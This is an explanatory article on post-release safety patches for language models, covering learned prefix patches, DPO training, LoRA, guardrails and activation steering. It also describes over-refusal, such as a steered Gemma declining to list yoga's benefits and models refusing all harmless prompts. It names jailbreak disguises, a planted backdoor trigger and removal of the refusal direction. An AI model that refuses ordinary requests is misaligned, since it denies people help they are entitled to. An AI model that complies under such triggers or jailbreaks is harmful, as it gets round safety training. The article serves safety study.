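# Safety patches for large language models: how fixes made between releases work, and how well they last

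## What a safety patch is and which failures it targets

A safety patch is a small, separately made change that corrects unsafe behaviour in a released language model or in the system around it. A large language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Vendors first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, a stage researchers call alignment. Alignment leaves gaps, some of which are discovered only after many people are using the model. Like the software fixes it is named after, a patch closes such a gap without waiting for the next full release.

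Researchers have several names for safety patching. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, use "model repair" to mean changing only the parts of a model that cause the error. Others call it realignment or patching. Some patches leave the model itself unchanged. Most controlled tests use open models, which anyone can download, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Vendors publish much less about fixes to their own flagship models.

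### Why vendors want fixes between releases

Major versions of large language models typically come out once or twice a year, as Arif, Murugesan and colleagues noted in *Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025). Until the next version, customers use a model whose faults may be widely known. Most organisations can't afford to train a new model from scratch to fix one fault. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

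The realistic alternative is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs far less, but ordinary fine-tuning can change any parameter, including those unrelated to the fault, and Li and Wang warn that performance on unrelated tasks can suffer. The vendor then has to test the whole model again. There is also often little to train on, because failures reach the vendor as occasional user reports. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on adapting guardrails after release, describes such reports as a poor match for repeated retraining.

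According to Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *FORGE*, anyone who finds a fault in a model after release has three unattractive options: retrain the model, fine-tune it broadly and risk breaking what worked, or put up with the fault. All three seem disproportionate when the model behaves normally on the vast majority of inputs. A patch is meant to be a fourth option. Arif and colleagues present their patches as a stopgap until the next release and say that full alignment is still necessary.

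### One request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot how to break into another firm's computers and steal its designs. Before the application sends this request to the model, it puts a system prompt in front of it, which is text the operator uses to tell the model how to behave. Rewriting that text is the easiest fix available, but it is unreliable. When Arif and colleagues tried a plain safety instruction on models they had deliberately made too compliant, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 68% to 28% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 70% to 57% on Mistral-7B.

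Software next splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents it. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A policy patch then adds a few dozen vectors, found by training, in front of the user's own. If *E* is the sequence of embeddings for the request and *P* is the patch, the model receives [*P*; *E*] instead of *E*. The vectors in *P* need not match any token in the vocabulary, so they can steer the model in ways that no typed instruction could.

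The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of numbers, called weights, and passes the result on. The weights store what the model has learned and stay the same between requests. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew for each request. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs. In its simplest form, it adds a vector *v* that researchers have found to be associated with refusing, so that an activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Some methods steer only when the activations look like those of a harmful request.

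A weight patch changes the model's tables of weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, and the change applies to every request, including harmless ones. Many weight patches take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained matrices that an engineer can attach to a model's layers, remove later or merge into the weights. The adapter is small because it stores Δ*W* as the product of two thin matrices. A full 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many.

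At the top of the stack, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The model would therefore produce its answer to the hacking request one token at a time, and some repair methods make use of this. Hsu and colleagues built one that looks for the token at which an answer turns toxic and edits the weights to make that token less likely there.

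A guardrail is a separate model that screens the request before the main model receives it, the answer before the user does, or both. Guardrails can be small, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and a vendor can replace one without changing the main model. Anthropic did this in mid-2026 with a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. The classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

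A fix can be made inside or outside the model, and neither is clearly better. Li and Wang point out that runtime filters add delay and leave the mechanism that produced the bad answer unchanged. Safety that is only in the weights is expensive to update, and Ming and colleagues argue that it provides no second line of defence once someone bypasses it. Large vendors use both. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of one system.

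### The failures

Toxic text is the most straightforward target. Arif and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the opening of a sentence that contained an insult and a death threat, and the model completed it with a sexual threat. The prompt did not ask for harmful help, but the model continued in the same tone.

Gender bias is less obvious. Given the prompt "My friend likes gray color, and", Vicuna-7B wrote about a "he", although nothing in the prompt indicated a man. Two scores measure this bias. The gender attribute score is the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word. The gender logits difference uses the model's word probabilities. It is the gap between the total probabilities of female and male words, divided by their sum. If male words get 0.3 and female words get 0.1, the score is 0.5, even if the model writes neither.

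The failure in the hacking example is compliance with a harmful request, where a model starts listing methods when it ought to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, usually by disguising the request. Ming and colleagues encountered familiar harmful requests rewritten as role-play, as mathematical symbols and in classical Chinese. But *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 400 confirmed failures from eight open models, also counts some undisguised questions as jailbreaks, such as how to silence a pistol with household materials. A patch "against jailbreaks" may therefore have been tested on clever disguises or only on blunt requests.

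Fine-tuning a model on a customer's own material can also make it answer requests that it used to refuse. How much safety is lost depends heavily on the material. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on harmful examples, in one case only 100 of them. Afterwards, 10% to 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful test requests were safe, and 2% to 5% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

Models published for ordinary purposes drift much less. In Han and Takahashi (2026), *Safety Direction Adapter*, eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than that model. One of the eight is the base model, which had no instruction training. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points. One derivative scored 6 points higher than the original.

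A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model's weights by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In an example from *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the phrase "current year: 2026". The attacker trains the model to refuse when someone asks how to hunt jaguars and evade wildlife patrols, but to comply when the same request follows the trigger. Unlike a jailbreak, which works on an unaltered model through the prompt alone, a backdoor stays in the model and has no effect until someone uses the trigger.

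The last group is harms that the model or guardrail was not trained to handle. A bank using the guardrail described by Ming and colleagues found that it let through requests for help with gambling. Such requests look like ordinary traffic, and the guardrail's training had not covered the topic. Guardrails can sometimes handle topics missing from their training, however. In an experiment in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a guardrail trained without four risk topics still performed well on most of them. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%.

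Several of these failures look alike from the outside. When a user reports one harmful answer, the vendor cannot tell from that report whether a weak spot in alignment or a planted trigger caused it. Gao and colleagues start from this position. The cause matters for the repair, because a patch that teaches the model to refuse the reported prompt may leave a planted trigger working everywhere else.

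### Measuring a fix

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Some papers instead report a safety rate, the share of answers that are safe. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of several sampled answers is toxic, so it depends strongly on how many samples the testers draw. If a model produces a toxic continuation one time in ten, independently each time, five samples per prompt give a toxic rate of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 25 samples, the rate is 93%. Toxic rates from different papers are comparable only when the number of samples matches.

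Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Another model usually judges whether an answer is a refusal and whether an attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes. Canesse and colleagues compared the classifier WildGuard with the majority view of three people on 202 answers, and the two agreed on 92.6%. WildGuard missed 11 refusals and wrongly labeled 4 other answers as refusals, so differences of a few points between patches deserve little weight.

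Researchers use perplexity and MMLU to check whether a patch has damaged a model's general ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Li and Wang measure the repaired model's perplexity on standard texts to test its language ability. Arif and colleagues use an unpatched Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of the patched model's output, which tests fluency. Lower is better in both cases. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, used to check whether a model has lost knowledge.

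Guardrails classify text as safe or unsafe, and their usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged text that is harmful) and recall (the share of harmful text that is flagged). A low value for either lowers the score. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), F1 for unsafe content ranges from 25 out of 100 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to 80 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

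No single number is enough to evaluate a patch, because one with a good attack success rate or F1 score can still refuse many legitimate requests. If a patch blocks 95 of 100 harmful prompts and also refuses 30 of 100 harmless ones, its attack success rate is 5%. Counting each refusal as a detection, its precision is 76% (95 of 125), its recall is 95%, and its F1 score is 0.84. If the patched model then serves 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the same rates mean that it stops 95 harmful requests and refuses 2,970 legitimate ones, about 31 for every harmful request stopped. The refusal rate for harmless requests in real traffic would probably be lower, since testers tend to pick harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But people who do ask such questions, such as a nurse asking about fatal doses, would still be refused 30% of the time.

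Real patches come close to these invented figures. One steering method that Canesse and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B raised refusals of harmful prompts and their variants from 31% to 82%, but it also raised refusals of closely related harmless prompts from 3% to 29%. The MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so anyone who checked only general knowledge would have missed the damage.

A patch has to cover variants of the failure, because one that stops only the reported wording has repaired very little. Canesse and colleagues therefore generate 19 rewordings of each failure, including paraphrases, French and Spanish translations and misspellings. A patch also has to leave other behaviour alone. To test this, they use ten harmless prompts per failure, five with the same structure as the harmful prompt and five that reuse its key words. If the base model answered one of these prompts and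 the patched model unnecessarily refuses it, that is a regression, meaning that something that worked before a change works worse after it.

A fix may not last. Customers fine-tune patched models, and attackers look for ways around the patches. Vendors also add new patches, and training on a later fix can weaken an earlier one, which researchers call forgetting. A test on the day of release cannot detect forgetting that happens afterward.

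## Learned prefixes that steer a model toward a safer one

Developers corrected models with written instructions before anyone trained a patch. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (2024), a paper on urgent repairs to models that write software, lists prompt changes and small parameter updates as ways to correct a model without interrupting service.

Wording that works is hard to find. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Self-Reminder, a hand-written prompt that tells the model to act responsibly, against six kinds of jailbreak. The prompt cut the average attack success rate from 51.5% to 6.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 98.5% to 48.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has weaker safety training. It also made the Llama model less useful. The model's win rate, the share of ordinary instructions on which an automatic judge prefers its answer to a fixed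 competitor's, dropped from 81.4% to 64.8%.

Xiong and colleagues therefore automated the search for wording. Their program takes a hand-written prompt, has a language model rewrite it many times, and gives each version *d* a score:

*S*(*d*) = *a* · log p(refusal | jailbreak, *d*) + *b* · log p(helpful answer | harmless request, *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between refusing and helping. The program keeps the best-scoring versions, replaces some words with synonyms, exchanges sentences between versions and scores the results again. The training material contained only 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones.

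The best prompts brought the average attack success rate down to 3.8% on Llama and 2.0% on Mistral. Llama's win rate was 83.0%, slightly higher than with no defence, but that was the best of three searches from different starting prompts, and the average of the three was 76.1%. Mistral's win rate fell from 90.3% to 75.1%. Attackers who could adjust their jailbreaks to the protected model succeeded more often, on average 15.9% of the time on Llama and 46.9% on Mistral.

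The most effective prompts are strange, and neither mentions harm. The one for Llama reads "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question", and the one for Mistral instructs the model to begin with an apology if the query is about "defective components". Xiong and colleagues count readability as an advantage of their method, but reading these prompts doesn't reveal why they stop jailbreaks. If the most effective wording doesn't have to make sense, there is little reason to restrict the search to words.

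### Fifty vectors instead of a sentence

Prompt tuning drops that restriction. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced it in 2021 as a way to adapt a language model to a new task with few resources. A developer puts a few vectors in front of the request's embeddings and measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The training program then calculates how a small change to each number in the vectors would affect this error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. The model's weights don't change.

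In a November 2025 paper that they have since revised, Arif and colleagues proposed that vendors distribute such prefixes the way software companies distribute patches. Their policy patch *P* consists of 50 vectors. It affects the answer through attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier positions in the text as it processes each token. Because *P* comes before everything else, the model can use it when processing every token of the request and the answer. Removing *P* restores the base model exactly.

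The patch for Llama-2-7B consists of 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion. The vectors take up 0.41 megabytes at two bytes per number, or 0.82 at four. Arif and colleagues report a file of 4.71 megabytes, about 6 to 12 times as large, so it probably holds other data too. Even at that size, the patch downloads in under a second on a 100-megabit connection, compared with about 19 minutes for the full 13-gigabyte model.

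Chen (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, used the same idea against a different threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Chen trained the embeddings of a few special tokens to protect the model. Developers can leave the tokens out when security matters less and get the original model's behaviour back. A policy patch offers the same choice, but only to someone who can feed vectors directly into the model. A customer who sends text to a vendor's service has to wait for the vendor to install one.

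The position of the patch may also matter. Xiong and colleagues compared written prompts placed before and after the request on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and those placed after it worked better. Against an attack that searches for a string of characters to defeat the defence, the average attack success rate was 15% with the prompt after the request and 57% with it before. A policy patch goes before the request. Its trained vectors may behave differently from words, but the comparison is a reason to test both positions.

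### How the patch learns from a reference model

Training requires prompts that bring out the fault and a reference model that handles them better. Ideally, the patched model would give every possible answer the same probability as the reference model does. Write ρ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the reference model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*y* | [*P*; *x*]) for the patched model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between the two:

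KL = Σ ρ(*y* | *x*) · log [ρ(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | [*P*; *x*])], summed over all answers *y*

It is zero when the two models agree completely, and the ideal patch makes its average over all prompts as small as possible.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token answers. Sampling answers would make the sum manageable, but calculating it would still require the probabilities ρ, which can't be recovered from text alone. Models from different families also split text into different tokens, so their token probabilities can't be matched one to one.

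Text is nevertheless enough to train on. The divergence equals a term that doesn't depend on *P*, plus the average of −log π(*y* | [*P*; *x*]) over the reference model's answers. Anyone with a sample of those answers can estimate this average and reduce it without ever knowing the divergence itself. That is what imitation does, the first stage of training. For a reference answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

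*L*₁(*P*) = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | [*P*; *x*], *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over all positions *t*

The loss falls as the patched model gives each token of the reference answer a higher probability. Arif and colleagues use one answer per prompt, which the reference model produces by always choosing its most likely next token. The patch therefore learns how the reference model typically answers, but not the full range of its answers.

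The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Each training example now has a preferred answer *y*⁺ from the reference model and a rejected answer *y*⁻ from the base model. In the usual form of DPO, training compares the patch with a frozen copy of itself, *P*₀, saved at the end of the imitation stage. Let

*r*(*y*) = log π(*y* | [*P*; *x*]) − log π(*y* | [*P*₀; *x*])

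so that *r* is positive if an answer has become more likely since then. The loss is

*L*₂(*P*) = −log σ(β [*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both values of *r* are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

The pairs have to be clear-cut to be useful. For toxicity, Arif and colleagues had both models answer each prompt 25 times and scored the answers with Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1. The preferred answer is the least toxic one from the reference model. Two filters then decide whether a pair goes into the training set:

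toxicity(*y*⁺) ≤ 0.5 and toxicity(*y*⁻) − toxicity(*y*⁺) > 0.3

A pair with scores of 0.1 and 0.8 passes. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.95, the winner threshold of 0.5 excludes the pair, because the patch would otherwise learn to prefer a toxic answer. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, the margin of 0.3 excludes it, since a difference that small may only be noise in the scoring.

Neither imitation nor DPO is enough alone. With a patch that Arif and colleagues trained only by imitation, the model wrote fluently but was nearly as toxic as the base model. Imitation raises the probability of good answers but never shows the model a bad one. After this stage, the patched model favoured the safe answer in a pair only about half the time. DPO alone reduced toxicity but sharply raised perplexity. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely,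 as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability can then go to text that is neither toxic nor coherent. Training by imitation first gives DPO a fluent patch to start from.

The vectors' starting values also affect how well the patch works. Arif and colleagues copied the embeddings of a short instruction, such as "Generate fair and unbiased responses", into the patch before training. On Llama-2-7B, this gave non-toxic results for 82% of prompts, compared with 34% when the vectors started as random numbers. The differences were smaller for gender bias (16 percentage points) and harmful requests (4 percentage points).

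When Arif and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.3, average toxicity fell from about 0.24 to 0.12 and perplexity rose from 10.8 to 13.2. These changes suggest that the model moved further from its starting point, although in the theory behind DPO a higher β keeps it closer. A likely reason is that β also multiplies the size of each early training step. With a low learning rate and a fixed number of passes through the data, larger steps take the patch further. At 0.7, toxicity hardly improved and perplexity rose above 14.

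### Toxic text

The toxicity tests used the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Arif and colleagues trained on about 90% of it, or 1,079 examples, and tested on 120 prompts. The base models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The reference models were detoxified versions of the same three, published earlier by another research group.

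In the revised paper, the toxic rate falls from 99.2% to 12.5% on Llama-2 and from 98.3% to 45.8% on Llama-3. Another set of results, with five sampled answers per prompt, includes the reference models and MMLU:

| Model | Measure | Unpatched | Written safety instruction | Policy patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| | Perplexity | 8.80 | 12.90 | 10.79 | 9.67 |
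| | MMLU | 45.7% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Toxic rate | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% |
| | Perplexity | 8.20 | 11.43 | 13.87 | 9.29 |
| | MMLU | 66.0% | 64.3% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Aya-23-8B | Toxic rate | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| | Perplexity | 8.92 | 10.42 | 12.99 | 10.77 |
| | MMLU | 49.4% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 48.2% |

The patch made all three models far less toxic. The written instruction barely helped, and two of the models had a slightly higher toxic rate with it. On Llama-2 and Aya-23, the patched model was even less toxic than its reference, probably because the preferred answer in each training pair was the best of 25 from the reference model and therefore safer than its average answer.

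The figures from Arif and colleagues only partly support their claim that patches preserve fluency. Perplexity rose on all three models, each time by more than it did with the reference model. On Llama-3 it rose by 69%, compared with 13% for the reference model. The two Llama models kept their general knowledge, but Aya-23 lost 5.4 points on MMLU, and its score on the computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. Aya-23 also had the lowest toxic rate, and Arif and colleagues suggest that suppressing toxicity this strongly can make a model lose some of its abilities.

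The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. For toxicity patches on Llama-2, the paper gives remaining toxic rates of 12.5% and 18.3%, and also 43% and 0% in experiments on combining patches. Some of this spread comes from differences between the tests, since the 43% test used 25 answers per prompt instead of five, and the unpatched model in the 0% test had a toxic rate of only 55%. Arif and colleagues report similar results after repeating the five-answer test with a different random seed. But this is weak evidence that the results are stable, because one of the repeated figures, 1.4% for Aya-23, cannot come from 120 prompts. One toxic prompt would give 0.8% and two would give 1.7%.

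To check whether the toxicity patches worked beyond their training prompts, Arif and colleagues also tested them on AttaQ, a separate set of adversarial questions. The toxic rate fell from 75% to 0% on Llama-2, from 70.8% to 0% on Aya-23 and from 58.3% to 16.7% on Llama-3. All three patched models did better than their reference models. The improvement carries over to new prompts, but the test seems to have been small, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests about 24 prompts. Even with no toxic responses to 24 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

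The reference model doesn't have to be related to the base model, because training uses only the text the reference model generates. The patched Llama-2 had a toxic rate of 8.3% when trained on answers from Aya-23 and 5.0% with answers from Llama-3, compared with 18.3% with answers from its own detoxified version. Llama-3 also did slightly better with answers from other models, while Aya-23 did slightly worse. A vendor could therefore patch an old model for toxicity without first building a safer version of it. Arif and colleagues didn't test this for other failures.

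### Gender bias

For gender bias, the base models were Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. Arif and colleagues made the reference models themselves, using an existing fine-tuning method that rewards neutral wording and equal probabilities for male and female words. They gave each training answer a bias score, the average of its gender attribute score and gender logits difference, and required the scores of the two answers in a pair to differ by more than 0.1.

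In the revised paper, the patch cut the share of sentences containing a gendered word from 29% to 1% on Llama-2, from 31% to 0% on Vicuna-7B and from 33% to 0% on Vicuna-13B. It had less effect on the gender skew in the models' word probabilities, measured by the gender logits difference. The difference fell from 0.64 to 0.26 on Vicuna-7B, about the same as in its reference model, but only from 0.67 to 0.47 on Llama-2 and from 0.45 to 0.43 on Vicuna-13B, whose reference model reached 0.14.

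The sample answers also suggest that the patched Vicuna-7B may be giving stock answers that ignore details of the prompt. When the prompt was about a friend who likes gray, the model wrote that the friend "is very social and outgoing", then went on about learning, travel and an unusual sense of humour. It wrote almost exactly the same text for a friend who likes collecting. Neither answer mentions the colour or the collection. Stock text without pronouns gets a perfect gender attribute score, and perplexity doesn't reveal the problem because the text is fluent. Two examples are too few to show how common this is. Measuring how much the answers vary from prompt to prompt could show it, but Arif and colleagues report such a measure only for toxicity, not for bias.

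### Harmful requests

The patch's strongest results are on harmful requests. Arif and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It cut the attack success rate to 0% on all three models, from 68% on Gemma and Llama-3 and 70% on Mistral. It also stopped every jailbreak they tried.

However, Arif and colleagues had made these models too compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions, so they were unlike the models a vendor would release. The reference models had learned from a set of refusals, and the patch learned from prompts in the same dataset. The experiment shows that 50 vectors can make a compliant model refuse. A vendor would more often want to fix a model that already refuses most harmful requests but fails on a few unusual ones, and those failures may be harder to remove.

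The judge was not independent of the training either, because the same guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, selected the answer pairs clear enough to train on and classified the test answers as safe or unsafe. Perspective API had both roles in the toxicity experiment. A patch can therefore score better by fitting the judge's particular standards, including its mistakes. Arif and colleagues list dependence on judges as a limitation of their work.

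The patched model and the reference model have identical perplexity to four decimal places on all three backbones: 9.0158 for Gemma, 9.2847 for Mistral and 8.7634 for Llama-3. Identical answers would explain this, but the sample answers from Mistral differ. When asked for an app that helps users commit fraud, the patched and reference versions both refused, but in different words. Most likely, someone copied one set of figures from the other or scored the same answers twice. The 0% attack success rates reported next to these figures deserve some caution until someone repeats the experiment.

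The largest gap is that Arif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. All 320 test requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Over-refusal is a real possibility because every preferred answer in the training data is a refusal, so no example rewards the model for helping. The MMLU scores don't show whether it occurred, since they come from the toxicity patches.

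Others who trained inputs for frozen models took precautions against this. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that training on refusals can lead a model to refuse every request. Its method uses a small network that adjusts the embeddings of the system prompt to suit each request. The training loss rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the unpatched model's own answers can serve as examples for the latter. On five models of up to 8 billion parameters, refusals of harmful requests rose by up to 80% and compliance with harmless ones by up to 90%. These are the best cases, but they show that one set of trained inputs can improve both. The search by Xiong and colleagues also rewarded helpful answers. A policy patch could include harmless requests in the same way, with little extra effort.

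### Costs and the comparison with LoRA

Training a toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Training the detoxified reference model took about 96 GPU-hours and 24,576 pairs of answers, so Arif and colleagues describe the patch as 56 times faster to train. That figure excludes the time spent training the reference model, even though the patch learns from its answers. If no safer model exists yet, a vendor has to train both.

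A LoRA adapter is a closer competitor, since it is also small and removable. Arif and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-2 on the same data in the same two stages. The rank in the table is the width of the adapter's thin matrices, and toxicity is the average score of the worst answer to each prompt:

| Method | Trained parameters | Training time | Extra time per answer | Remaining toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
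| Policy patch, 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.14 hours | 24% | 0.21 |

The patch has about 200 times fewer parameters than the larger adapter, but training it is only about 20% faster because the training program still has to trace the error back through every layer of the model to work out how to change the vectors, even though the layers themselves stay fixed. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem and used only models with at most 8 billion parameters, because tracing errors through larger ones needed too much memory.

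An adapter slows the model's answers only while the software computes the adapter's matrices separately in every layer. Merging the adapter into the weights removes the delay, whereas the patch always takes up 50 positions in the input. The two also need similar amounts of storage. At two bytes per number, the rank-1 adapter needs about 5 megabytes, roughly the size of the reported patch file. The patch's remaining advantage is that it leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next, which a merged adapter does not allow.

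Arif and colleagues recommend LoRA to anyone who wants the lowest toxicity and can accept the extra overhead. In their other experiments, however, a patch with 100 vectors reduced toxicity to about 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the larger LoRA adapter, and used about 1% as many parameters. A 10-vector patch left toxicity at 0.28. The researchers settled on 50 vectors because 100 need twice the memory and add more delay, but many operators would probably accept that, since the overhead starts at only 2.5%. The published comparison uses one patch length and two adapter ranks. A fair comparison would tune the adapter as carefully as the patch.

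### Why not deploy the reference model?

If a safer model already exists, a customer could switch to it instead of patching, and in the toxicity tests this would often have been the better choice. The reference models were the same size as the base models, free to download, and more fluent than the patched models. Aya-23's reference version also kept most of the knowledge that the patched version lost. Arif and colleagues say a patch is still preferable for devices with little storage or bandwidth, in emergencies where hours matter, and for companies that run many different models.

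The patch's small size is a good argument for using it on phones and other small devices, but comparing it with a 13-gigabyte download exaggerates the advantage. The detoxified Llama-2 was made with a form of LoRA training that trained 160 million parameters. A vendor could send only those parameters, about 320 megabytes, to customers who already have the base model. That download would be about 70 times the size of the patch, while the full model is about 2,800 times its size.

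How quickly a vendor can patch a new failure depends on whether an available model already handles it well. If one does, the vendor can collect its answers and train a patch the same day, and the results with teachers from other families suggest that this can work. There may be no such model for a newly discovered jailbreak. The vendor then has to build a reference model or write safe answers by hand before starting the 1.7 GPU-hours of training.

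A company with many models has to train and test a separate patch for each one, because embeddings differ between models and a patch for Llama-2 is useless on Aya-23. However, one reference model can supply the answers for all of them, and ten patches take up far less space than ten replacement models.

Arif and colleagues mention one more case, which may be the most convincing. A vendor may have a safer model that it doesn't want to release, while some customers still depend on an older one. The vendor can train a patch from the safer model's answers and send those customers the patch's 50 vectors without sharing the safer model's weights.

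## Steering internal activations, and the cost to nearby harmless requests

Activation steering strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, so unlike a policy patch, it doesn't need to learn from a safer model's answers. A vendor records the model's activations on a few hundred prompts, uses them to compute a vector, and adds that vector to the activations while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so leaving the vector out restores the base model.

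Making a model refuse more is easy this way. It is much harder to make it refuse only harmful requests.

### Finding and adding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations *h* for each group and took the difference:

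*r* = (average *h* on harmful prompts) − (average *h* on harmless prompts)

The vector *r* is the refusal direction. Each layer and each of the last few token positions before the answer gives a different vector, so the researchers tested them all on separate prompts and kept the most effective one. They then added it at every token position in the layer it came from, changing *h* to *h* + α*r*, with a strength α of 1.

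Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmless prompts average (2, 0) and harmful ones (5, 1), so *r* is (3, 1), and suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 4. A jailbreak has the activation (2, 1), so the model complies. Adding *r* moves it to (5, 2), and the model refuses. However, adding *r* to a harmless prompt at (2, 0) gives (5, 1), so the model refuses that too. Lowering α doesn't help, because both prompts start with the same first number and therefore pass 4 at the same α.

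Real models behave similarly. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent.

The evidence suggests that a more precise vector would not solve this problem. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer. The three models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Many of the directions were quite different from each other, but steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. With the hate speech direction, Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 harmful test prompts and all 100 harmless ones.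 The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals.

The steering strength also needs tuning for each model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), steering increased refusals most in Llama models and least in Gemma models.

### Four ways to decide when to steer

Plain activation steering, or AST, adds the vector to the model's activations on every prompt. The version used in later comparisons comes from Lee, Padhi and colleagues' *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). They took 100 ordinary instructions, followed each one first with the opening words of a refusal and then with those of a helpful answer, and computed the main direction in which the activations differed between the two groups. Since both groups contain the same instructions, the vector should represent refusal rather than any particular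 topic.

The same researchers proposed conditional activation steering, or CAST, which adds the refusal vector only when a condition is met. A second vector *c*, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, serves as the detector. In the basic version, the software steers if

|*h* · *c*| / (‖*h*‖ ‖*c*‖) > θ

The left side is 1 when the activation points in the same direction as *c* and 0 when it is at right angles to it. A search over training prompts picks the layer and the threshold θ, and can also reverse the comparison. In the two-number example, let *c* be (0, 1) and θ be 0.25. The jailbreak at (2, 1) scores 0.45, so the software steers it, while the ordinary prompt at (2, 0) scores 0 and is left unchanged. But a nurse's question about fatal doses might be at (2, 0.6), which scores 0.29, so the software adds the full vector and the model refuses to answer.

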